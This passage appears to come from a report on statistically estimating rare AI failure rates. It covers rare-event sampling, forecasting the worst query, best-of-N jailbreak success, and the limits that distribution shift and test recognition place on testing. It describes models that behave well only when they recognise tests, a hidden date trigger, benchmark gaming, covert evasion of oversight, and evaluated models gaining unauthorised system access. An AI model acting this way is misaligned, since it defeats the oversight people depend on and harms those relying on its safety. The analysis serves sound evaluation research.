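Testers can avoid these weights by sampling only from the original model and deciding partway through which replies to explore further. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics that does this. Testers start many replies at once and pause them at checkpoints. They group the unfinished replies by how likely each seems to end in failure, then copy some of the promising ones and drop some of the others. Each copy gets a smaller share of the probability, so every group's total stays the same.

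For example, the testers might start 100 replies, each representing 1% of the probability. At the first checkpoint, 96 look harmless and four look suspicious. The testers then run 50 continuations from each group. Each continuation from the harmless-looking group represents 1.92% of the probability, and each from the suspicious group represents 0.08%. If five continuations from the suspicious group and none from the other end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.08%, or 0.4%.

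Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average however the testers group the replies. The grouping affects only how many replies the method needs. The method uses the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished replies are likely to end in failure, so there is no need to train a separate model. The testers can also regrade the finished replies under a new definition of failure. A less safe model designed around the old definition might rarely fail in the new way.

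If failures usually develop from replies that look harmless at first, the method will mostly copy replies that don't lead to failures. Most tests will then give an estimate of zero and a few will give one that is much too high, so nearly every estimate will be wrong even if the estimates are right on average.

The savings can be much larger when the failure is an exact piece of text. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) presents a method for estimating how often a model will write a specified word. For half of the words in the study, the method matched the precision of plain sampling with at most 0.8% of the computation. The gains were largest for rare words, and some common words needed more computation than with plain sampling. The refund company could use such a method if the failure always involved the same command, but not if the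 failure were "misleads the customer", which an agent can do in many different ways.

### Blending two models and extrapolating

*Logit path extrapolation* also uses a less safe version of the model, but replaces the weights with a trend line. Its developers, Pernice and Aranguri, tested it in 2026 on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model. The less safe version was the same model with its tendency to refuse removed.

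A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method blends the two models' scores:

blended logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × less safe logit.

At α = 1 the blend is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe one. The testers then proceed as follows:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards zero in steps of 0.05, with ten runs at each step, until the model fails at least half the time.
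2. Turn around and move back towards 1, with up to 100 runs at each step, until a step has no failures.
3. Plot the logarithm of the failure rate against α, fit a straight line to the points, and extend it to α = 1.

If the blended model fails 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7, its failure rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α. Extending that trend to α = 1 gives a forecast of about 1 failure in 3,200 runs. If testers had by chance seen three failures in 100 runs at α = 0.7 instead of one, the forecast would be about 1 in 200. A real fit would normally use more than two points, which makes the forecast more stable.

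The method assumes that the line stays straight where failures are too rare for testers to observe. In the simplest case, where the reply depends on a single choice between two tokens, the logarithm of the odds of failure would be exactly linear in α, and for rare failures the odds are almost equal to the probability. This linearity isn't guaranteed for long replies. Pernice and Aranguri found that the line was roughly straight in their tests, but they warn that it might not be in other settings.

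They checked the method against 100,000 runs per prompt. They started with 200 harmful requests and kept those the model had not complied with in 100 runs. They then tested how well each method could identify which of these requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 runs. Logit path extrapolation matched the accuracy of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs.

This figure measures how well the method sorts requests into two groups, not whether the estimated failure rates are accurate enough to compare with a limit. The check cannot test rates much below 1 in 100,000, so a company that wanted to know whether a rate was above or below 1 in a million would be extrapolating the line beyond the evidence.

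Logit path extrapolation also beat importance sampling in these tests. However, Pernice and Aranguri took their importance samples from the fully altered model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues used to stabilize the weights, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better when both are well tuned. Extrapolation doesn't need the probability of a complete reply, which avoids the unstable weights that long replies can produce in importance sampling. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying extrapolation to a whole red-team campaign, with each campaign scored as a pass or a failure, but they have not reported results for this.

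### Forecasting the worst query

These methods estimate how often a model fails on a message that the testers already have. The company also needs to know about the messages it hasn't seen. Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst of n future queries will be, using a much smaller sample of m queries from the same population. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each query in the sample.
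2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. For each, find the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores.

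Suppose the refund company tests 1,000 messages. The failure probability exceeded by 1% of them is 1 in a million, and the one exceeded by 0.1% is 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. According to the method, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of messages:

| Number of messages | Failure probability of the worst message |
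|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (from the sample) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (from the sample) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

In this example, a test with one reply per message would almost certainly find no failures, yet the company should expect some customer to send a message that gets a failing reply 1 time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000.

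The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than three on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and these errors could lead a company to release a dangerous agent. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

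In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular dangerous sentence, rather than collecting replies. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. These probabilities can also be tiny, so some of the large errors may not matter in practice.

In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 100 to 500 actual replies per query. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But 1,000 queries with 100 replies each take 100,000 runs, so counting only queries overstates how much the method saves. They propose importance sampling to reduce the number of runs.

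Angell and colleagues later combined their estimates in this way. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict how dangerous the worst of the remaining requests would be, and the predictions were close. Their calculation used the distribution of the failure rates they had estimated instead of extending a line beyond the sample, so it couldn't predict a request worse than any in the sample.

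The worst message might be one dangerous message among a million safe ones, so a forecast for it doesn't give the agent's failure rate. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one reply, which is closer to what the refund company wants to know. When they used a sample of 1,000 queries to forecast for up to 500,000, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. They found that the chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous, because small probabilities add up.

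All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same population as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the population changes, as it would if customers shared a message that worked. Their forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude. They believe the line would continue to billions of queries, but checking this would require a test of that size. The forecasts are also based on just ten queries, so a different sample could give a noticeably different line.

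### Predicting success after many attempts

An attacker can send the same request repeatedly, so the company may want to know how many requests would eventually succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for predicting this from a small number of attempts.

Each request has its own probability of success per attempt. SABER assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, the same flexible curve that describes clustered trials in the beta-binomial model. The curve has two parameters, α and β, and the testers estimate them from the number of successes for each request. For large N, the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts is approximately

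1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The parameter α (unrelated to the α in logit path extrapolation) depends on how many requests have very low probabilities of success. A low α means that many requests hold out for a long time.

The version that worked best in most tests starts from the share that succeeded within the n attempts the testers actually made:

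predicted share at N = 1 − (1 − share at n) × (n/N)^α.

If 70% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests that have not succeeded, so the formula predicts 85% success within 1,000 attempts and about 92% within 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using three ways of generating attempts, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true one, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its predictions were usually too low because it assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts could never succeed.

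The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. One method of generating attempts had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. A company that ranks attacks by their success rate on a single attempt could defend against the wrong one.

In all 12 combinations tested, at least 72% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, so the results don't show how well SABER would work for a model that resists nearly every request. SABER's prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by as much as six percentage points. The predictions also extended only to ten times the number of attempts in the sample.

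The choice of curve matters more for longer forecasts. Under a Beta distribution, no request has a success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted share approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues describe an alternative in which a fraction of requests can never succeed, so the share levels off below 100%. A hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a million attempts. Forecasts for very large numbers of attempts therefore depend on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

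### Whether an estimate can certify safety

An estimate is a best guess at the failure rate, whereas a certificate limits the chance of passing an unsafe system, whatever its failures look like. Under the usual assumptions about sessions and graders, plain sampling can provide a certificate, because if the system's failure rate is at the company's limit, three million sessions have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure.

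A less safe version of the model can't provide that guarantee with fewer runs. Each version's probabilities for all possible replies add up to 1, so the less safe version can't give every reply more often than the original does. The failures might be the replies that it gives least often relative to the original. If those replies make up a millionth of the original's output, the less safe version produces them at most once in a million runs on average, so the guarantee still requires at least as many runs without a failure.

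Importance sampling saves runs only when the less safe version produces failing replies more often. If the refund company's agent makes forbidden payments because customers talk it out of refusing, a version that rarely refuses should make them more often. But if the agent also sometimes misreads a decimal point, weakening its tendency to refuse may not make that error more common. A low estimate would then cover only the payments that result from persuasion.

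In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gave the more extreme example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the test sessions contain no sign of that date, the model's failure probability in them could be zero. Repeating the sessions or fitting a curve to their results would not reveal the fault, and testing a less safe version of the model, made by weakening its refusals, probably would not either. For this reason, ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that methods that depend on finding bad inputs cannot make anyone confident that a system will never behave catastrophically.

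Activation extrapolation was meant to avoid this dependence. ARC illustrates the idea with a model that computes a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. Searching for a failure would be hopeless, but someone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and easily calculate the probability of failure. Testers might similarly use a description of a model's internal activity to calculate how often it would fail, without ever seeing it fail.

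That calculation still needs an assumption about the internal activity that can be wrong. The method Wu and Hilton tried treats two parts of the activity as independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this method tends to overestimate the rates of rare events, while importance sampling over inputs often finds no failures and so gives an estimate of zero. They developed an alternative that breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if there are six steps and one in ten of the cases that reach each step gets past it, the overall rate is 1 in a million, but the testers only have to estimate probabilities near 10%.

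The newer method was generally more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally. The older method could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it usually erred on the high side. A cautious company might therefore prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but it would still need evidence that the method does so for its own model and type of failure. So far, these comparisons have used only models with one to four layers.

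Proving that a model is dangerous is easier than proving that it is safe. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) examines the risk that a model will reproduce a passage of its training text almost word for word. Its method searches for probable versions of the passage and adds up their probabilities. Each version it finds is a possible output, so the total is a proven lower limit on the risk. In one example, the method proved that the probability was at least about 1%, with about as much computation as 20 plain samples. This lower limit was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 plain samples. A safety claim needs an upper limit, which would require the search to account for every version it had not found.

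The refund company can use these methods in the same one-sided way. If importance sampling finds forbidden payments and estimates their rate at well above 1 in a million, with reasonably stable weights, the company has good grounds to hold the agent back without running three million sessions. An estimate well below the limit is weaker evidence, because the agent may be safe or the method may have missed the failures. Testing the method on positive controls with planted faults that occur at known low rates could help the company judge which is more likely. Estimates near the true rates would be evidence that the method works for faults like the planted ones.

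## Claims that more trials cannot support

Every sample size in the earlier sections assumes that the test sessions come from the same population as the real ones and that the agent behaves the same way in both. If either assumption is false, running more test sessions only gives a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in tests.

### Test sessions that differ from real ones

Suppose the refund agent pays out above its limit whenever a customer attaches a photograph of a receipt, and at no other time. The testers write sessions that contain only text, so the agent passes every session whether they run a hundred or a million. If 30% of real customers attach a photograph, the agent fails in 30% of real sessions. An agent that handled photographs perfectly would have produced the same test results, so these results put no upper bound on the real failure rate.

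Including a few photographs in the test would hardly help. If they appeared in 1 of every 100,000 test sessions, the faulty agent would still have a 97% chance of passing a test of 2,995 sessions. Kaur argues more generally that the failures may all lie in situations that the test almost never includes but that make up almost all of real use. To rule this out, testers need an assumption that links test sessions to real use. The forecasting methods in the previous section also need such an assumption.

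Kaur also measured how much two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from 9,089 real queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Kaur used two similarity scores, one based on the words in each prompt and the other on a neural network's representation of the sentence. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other, but 0.057 and 0.055 against the real queries. By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so running both falls far short of covering ordinary use.

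That is not very surprising, since the benchmarks' designers wanted to imitate people with bad intentions and the real queries come mostly from ordinary users. The comparison therefore can't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and considers building one more urgent than making the benchmarks bigger. Similar wording also doesn't imply similar risk, and two sets of prompts that look nothing alike can cause failures equally often, so nobody can turn these scores into a limit on a failure rate.

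### A cap on the mismatch

The company can still draw a conclusion if it knows how different the two populations could be. Let Q(x) be the share of test sessions in which situation x occurs, P(x) its share of real sessions, and f(x) the agent's failure rate in that situation. If no situation is more than W times as common in real use as in the test, then P(x) is at most W × Q(x), and

real failure rate = Σ P(x) × f(x) ≤ W × Σ Q(x) × f(x) = W × test failure rate.

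The upper limit for real use is therefore at most W times the limit from the test. With 2,995 clean sessions, the company can claim a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the test population. If W is 5, the limit for real use is 1 in 200. To claim 1 in 1,000 for real use, the company has to show a rate below 1 in 5,000 in the test, which takes 14,978 clean sessions.

More trials can make up for a known W, but not for situations that the test leaves out. Suppose that 0.2% of real sessions are of kinds the test never includes. The agent might fail in all of them, so the company has to add 0.2 percentage points to its upper limit, however many trials it runs. That addition alone is twice its tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000.

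W is also difficult to know. Angry customers might make up 2% of test sessions and 10% of real ones, which suggests a ratio of 5. But if the test customers were only mildly angry and some real ones make threats, the ratio for threats is infinite. Attackers also seek out situations in which an agent fails, which can make those situations much more common than they were in the company's records.

### Modelling the operating conditions

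If the company knows how often each kind of session occurs and how often the agent fails in it, it can calculate the real failure rate rather than only an upper bound on it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so it scores 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a test with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the program's accuracy on German cats and dogs is 90.7%. A tester could calculate this from either test by weighting the accuracy for each animal by its share of the population.

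The first tester measured an error rate of 6%. Dogs are 4.3 times as common in Germany as in that test, so the reweighting bound on the error rate in Germany is 25.7%. The true rate there is 9.3%. The bound is loose because it covers the case where all the errors are on dogs.

Real systems face more than two kinds of input. Engineers call the conditions for which they design a system its *operational design domain*. Wiesbrock models the domain of a self-driving train by listing what it may encounter, including weather, signals, road crossings and people. Engineers state how common each option is and how the options depend on each other, such as warmer weather in summer. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

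This means that if the refund company describes its sessions by ten features with four options each, it has to estimate only 40 frequencies, rather than one for each of more than a million combinations. The testers can then draw sessions from the model, calculate how many they need, and reweight the results of older tests.

A run of such sessions without a failure supports an upper limit on the failure rate under the modelled conditions. The company still has to compare the model with records of real use, because it cannot find what the model omits by running more sessions drawn from it. A railway line suits this method because conditions there change slowly. The refund agent's customers, however, can type anything, and they may all start typing the same message once somebody finds one that works.

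### When safe and unsafe systems give the same results

The reweighting bound assumes that the agent fails equally often in a given situation whether the session is real or a test. This assumption may be false for an agent that can recognise tests. Suppose one agent never makes an unauthorised payment, and another makes them only in sessions it takes to be real. If the second agent recognises every test, both agents produce the same test results. The likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 after any number of test sessions, and the KL divergence, the average evidence per session, is zero. A company that was 70% sure before the test that it had the first kind of agent should still be 70% sure afterwards.

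Partial recognition reduces the evidence without always eliminating it. Suppose a safe agent fails in 0.1% of all sessions. An unsafe agent fails in 1% of sessions that it takes to be real and never in sessions that it recognises as tests. This table uses Wald's bound from earlier, with both errors at 5%:

| Share of tests the unsafe agent recognises | Its failure rate in the test | Evidence per session if the agent is safe, in nats | Minimum average sessions if the agent is safe |
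|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.0067 | 393 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.0024 | 1,105 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 0.0003 | about 8,600 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0 | No number is enough |

The unsafe agent fails in the test exactly as often as the safe one at 90% and half as often at 95%, which makes it look like the better agent.

The table assumes that an agent has an independent chance of recognizing the test in each session. An agent might instead work out once that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. If an unsafe agent has a 50% chance of doing this, a test with no failures is at most twice as likely from an agent that never fails as from the unsafe one. A company that starts with even odds that its agent is safe can therefore never become more than 67% confident, however many trials it runs.

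Kaur also argues that evidence from different tests may not simply add up. If a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, its behaviour in all the tests depends on that strategy, and ten kinds of test could provide barely more evidence than one. Kaur offers this as a reason to expect the limits on testing to get tighter, but says it is not a proof.

Testers usually can't tell which row of the table applies, since positive controls may not recognise tests as well as the real target does. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher, puts current models near the bottom, arguing that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human control. That would follow from the arithmetic if models recognised every test. It is hard to measure whether they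 recognise nearly every test, because a model that hides its behaviour may also hide that it has recognised a test.

Training can cause the same problem even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game them. A model that learned only to score well can get the same scores as one that learned to behave well, and repeating the benchmark won't distinguish them.

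#### What models did when told that nothing was real

Incidents from 2026 provide some evidence about models led to believe they are in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

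Anthropic found three of the cases in about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, or roughly 1 in 47,000. This failure rate applies to models that were told nothing outside the simulation was at stake. The rate might be much lower if the models knew the systems were real, or higher if models behave better when they think testers are watching. A count from one condition can't show the direction or size of the difference. Testers would have to run the same tasks under both beliefs and compare the results.

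### How Anthropic argued the case in August 2026

A developer that wants to claim its model would not secretly work against it therefore needs evidence other than clean sessions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to make such an argument. Its section on misalignment is about models that might, for instance, sabotage safety research or undermine a government's decisions. The section mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat stronger model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

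The report treats risk as the product of three factors: the probability of misalignment, the harm it would be expected to cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It also distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs and so should show up in tests, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

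Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has yet noticed very unlikely, and supports this with four kinds of evidence:

- experience with its earlier models
- experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models
- an examination of how it trained the current models
- a direct assessment of the current models' behaviour

For the context-dependent form, the report claims only that the expected harm is low. It argues that monitoring, restricted computing environments and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm in many of the remaining cases. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the previous rating was "very low" and that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent security incidents.

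Using several kinds of evidence is a sensible response to the limits of testing, because one check may catch a fault that another misses. But much of the argument in Anthropic's report depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

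A shared assumption of this kind limits how much confidence the separate checks can add. Suppose that each of four checks has a 10% chance of missing a misaligned model. If the misses are independent, all four checks miss it once in 10,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can evade all four, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, or 500 times as high. A fifth check that depends on the same assumption would not bring that chance below 5%.

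Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence for it comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise as such. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, since the context could be the model's confidence that it is no longer being tested. Anthropic lists both problems among the report's limitations, saying that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes and that context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

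#### Why METR was not convinced

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

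The criticism is about how well the evidence can distinguish low risk from high risk. If an assessment would probably conclude "low" in either case, that conclusion provides little evidence for either. METR (2026) had raised the same issue in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the report mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being evaluated.

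The October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's check.

A safety argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, and testers can't always establish the limits. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities from these results, and concluded that it would need to develop harder tasks. Running each of the 38 tasks a thousand times would have given precise success rates on those tasks, but it would not have established an upper bound. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable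 to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic.

### Changes after the test

A test result applies to the system the testers ran. If the refund company later replaces the model, rewrites its instructions or gives it a new tool, the 2,995 clean sessions don't limit the new agent's failure rate unless one assumes something about how the two versions are related. Changes around the model can matter as much as changes to the model itself, as better tools did in the computer-security example from the first section.

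By the reweighting argument, if the new agent is never more than W times as likely as the old one to produce any particular session, its failure rate is at most W times the old one's. But even a small change to the instructions can make W very large, because differences compound over a long session. If the new agent has a new tool, no finite W works, because the old agent could never have produced a session that used it.

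The company could instead state how confident it is that the new version is no worse, as in the conservative Bayesian method described earlier, or repeat the test. If it updates the agent every two weeks and needs 2,995 clean sessions each time, it will run nearly 78,000 sessions a year, so it might reasonably prefer to release fewer, larger updates. It would also have to date its claims. Anthropic's August report covers events only up to 15 July, which Mowshowitz considers a long gap at the current pace of development.

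### What realistic tests and monitoring can restore

The most direct remedy for mismatched inputs is to sample from real use. The refund company could take a random sample of last month's conversations and run the new agent on them in a copy of its systems where payments move no money. W would then be close to 1 for the opening messages, apart from any change in what customers ask since last month. Later messages are harder to reproduce because the recorded customers were replying to the old agent. The company would need people or a model to play the customers after the opening message.

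More realistic tests also make recognition less likely, which can help much more than adding sessions. In the example above, lowering the unsafe agent's recognition rate from 90% to 50% turns an impossible test into one that needs about 1,100 sessions on average, while doubling the number of sessions at 90% would achieve nothing. It is hard to show that recognition has fallen, because a model that stops mentioning that it might be in a test may still be noticing.

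Observing the agent after release removes the gap between test and use for the sessions observed. At a million sessions a day, one day with no unauthorised payments in the ledger gives an upper limit of about 3 in a million on the rate of such payments, for that day's customers and that version of the agent. To reduce the harm from any failures, the company could start with a few thousand sessions and have a person approve every payment before it goes out. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of much of Anthropic's evidence, agrees that well-monitored trial use inside a company is valuable.

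Monitoring can find incidents only in the transcripts it searches. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

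The number of transcripts is enormous, but the search has been checked on only four known incidents. It found all four, which gives a 95% lower limit of 47% on its sensitivity, assuming the known incidents resemble any it might have missed. Anthropic knew about all four when it designed the wider search, so they may have been easier to find than unknown ones. The transcripts also came from evaluations, training and similar work, so they are not a sample of customers' use.

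Observation also cannot cover conditions that have not yet arisen, such as the future date in Hilton's example. For a failure such as emptying the company's bank account, finding out afterwards is too late. To prevent that, the company needs a hard limit on transfers, like the payment block described earlier, which works whether or not the agent recognises tests.

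## Reporting a result and judging a published one

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pointed out that evaluations are experiments, but that people writing about them had largely ignored what other sciences know about planning and analysing experiments. Miller gave formulas for both. Two years later, many published safety results still leave out numbers a reader would need to apply such formulas.

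### How benchmarks and disclosures measure up

Kaur compared eight public evaluation suites, with between 250 and 2,100 items each, against the sample sizes that different claims require. Seven of the eight have the 299 items needed for a limit of 1 in 100. None has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000, and the largest has about a fourteenth of what a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires. For five of the suites, this table shows how often a system would get through every item without a failure at three true failure rates:

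| Suite | Items | Fails 1 in 100 | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

The table assumes independent items and considers only the size of each suite. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A perfect score on either is weak evidence of how a model responds to dangerous requests, however many items it has. Kaur puts all eight suites on one scale because people cite them to support the same kind of claim about deployment.

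The suites are less adequate for comparing two models. If the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one half as often, the chance of detecting the improvement ranges from 15% with XSTest to 59% with SafetyBench. Half the suites are large enough if the old model fails 8% of the time.

Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common failures and rejects the view that they are nearly worthless. A developer whose model has no failures on AdvBench can say that the result multiplies the odds of a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate by more than ten. Kaur considers that a stronger claim than any in current system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. For a harm that might occur once in 10,000 prompts, the same result supports only an upper limit of 1 in 174 on the harm's rate, and Kaur thinks the developer should publish that limit instead of reporting that it saw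 no harmful outputs.

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability have the same problem. The underpowered reports that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi identified matter because laws and voluntary commitments increasingly call for tests of such abilities before release. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 50 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 5.8%. That may be far too high if an attacker can try hundreds of times.

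Developers' documents often don't contain enough information for this kind of check. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result for a yes-or-no harm that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials. That was evidently the Claude 2 figure of four flagged prompts in 328, since the Claude 2 card was one of the nine. None of the nine described the clustering of trials well enough for a reader to adjust for it. Developers already have most of these numbers when a test ends, so publishing them would take little extra work.

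### Reading a system card

Batalis suggests asking what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports, two questions from the journal clubs where young scientists learn to read papers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states in its executive summary that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a way of getting around a model's safeguards. To calculate an upper limit on the chance that another attack campaign of the same kind would find such a jailbreak, a reader needs to know how many independent campaigns were run. If none found one, the limit is 26% after 10 campaigns, 5.8% after 50 and 1% after 300. The reader also needs to know how often the same campaigns succeed against a positive control.

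A count is more useful, but it can still mislead. Anthropic had a model review about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. If a review of that size found no instance of one kind, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 0.07%, assuming independent sessions and a perfect grader. If it found no instance of any kind, each limit would be 0.12% for 95% confidence in all eight limits together. The limits would be higher if the sessions came from only a few dozen scenarios.

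A third figure concerns how much weight to give the trials. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, the card gives little or no indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

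Suppose an unsafe model behaved well in all of those transcripts and failed at its usual rate in the other 57%. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 would then take about 5,250 clean transcripts instead of 2,995. The true increase could be smaller if the awareness made the model no safer, or larger if the tools missed some of it.

### What a report should state

A reader who wants to check a claim about a failure rate needs these items:

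| Item | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim and its tolerable rate | Nobody can test "safe" without a number |
| The population, the system version and the dates | A result for ordinary customers does not cover attackers or the next version |
| The unit of a trial | Ten campaigns of 100 probes are ten trials |
| Trials and failures, as whole numbers | "0.2%" could be 1 in 500, with an upper limit of 0.95%, or 200 in 100,000, with an upper limit of 0.22% |
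| The number of scenarios, the runs of each, and ρ | A thousand runs of 40 scenarios may be worth fewer than 300 independent ones |
| The grader's misses and false alarms | If the grader misses half the failures, the true limit is twice the apparent one |
| The upper limit, its confidence level and the method | Sixty clean runs give 4.9% with a one-sided limit and 6.0% with a two-sided one |
| The stopping rule | Repeated checking can double the risk of passing a bad system |
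| What the testers decided beforehand | Otherwise they could have chosen the threshold to fit the result |

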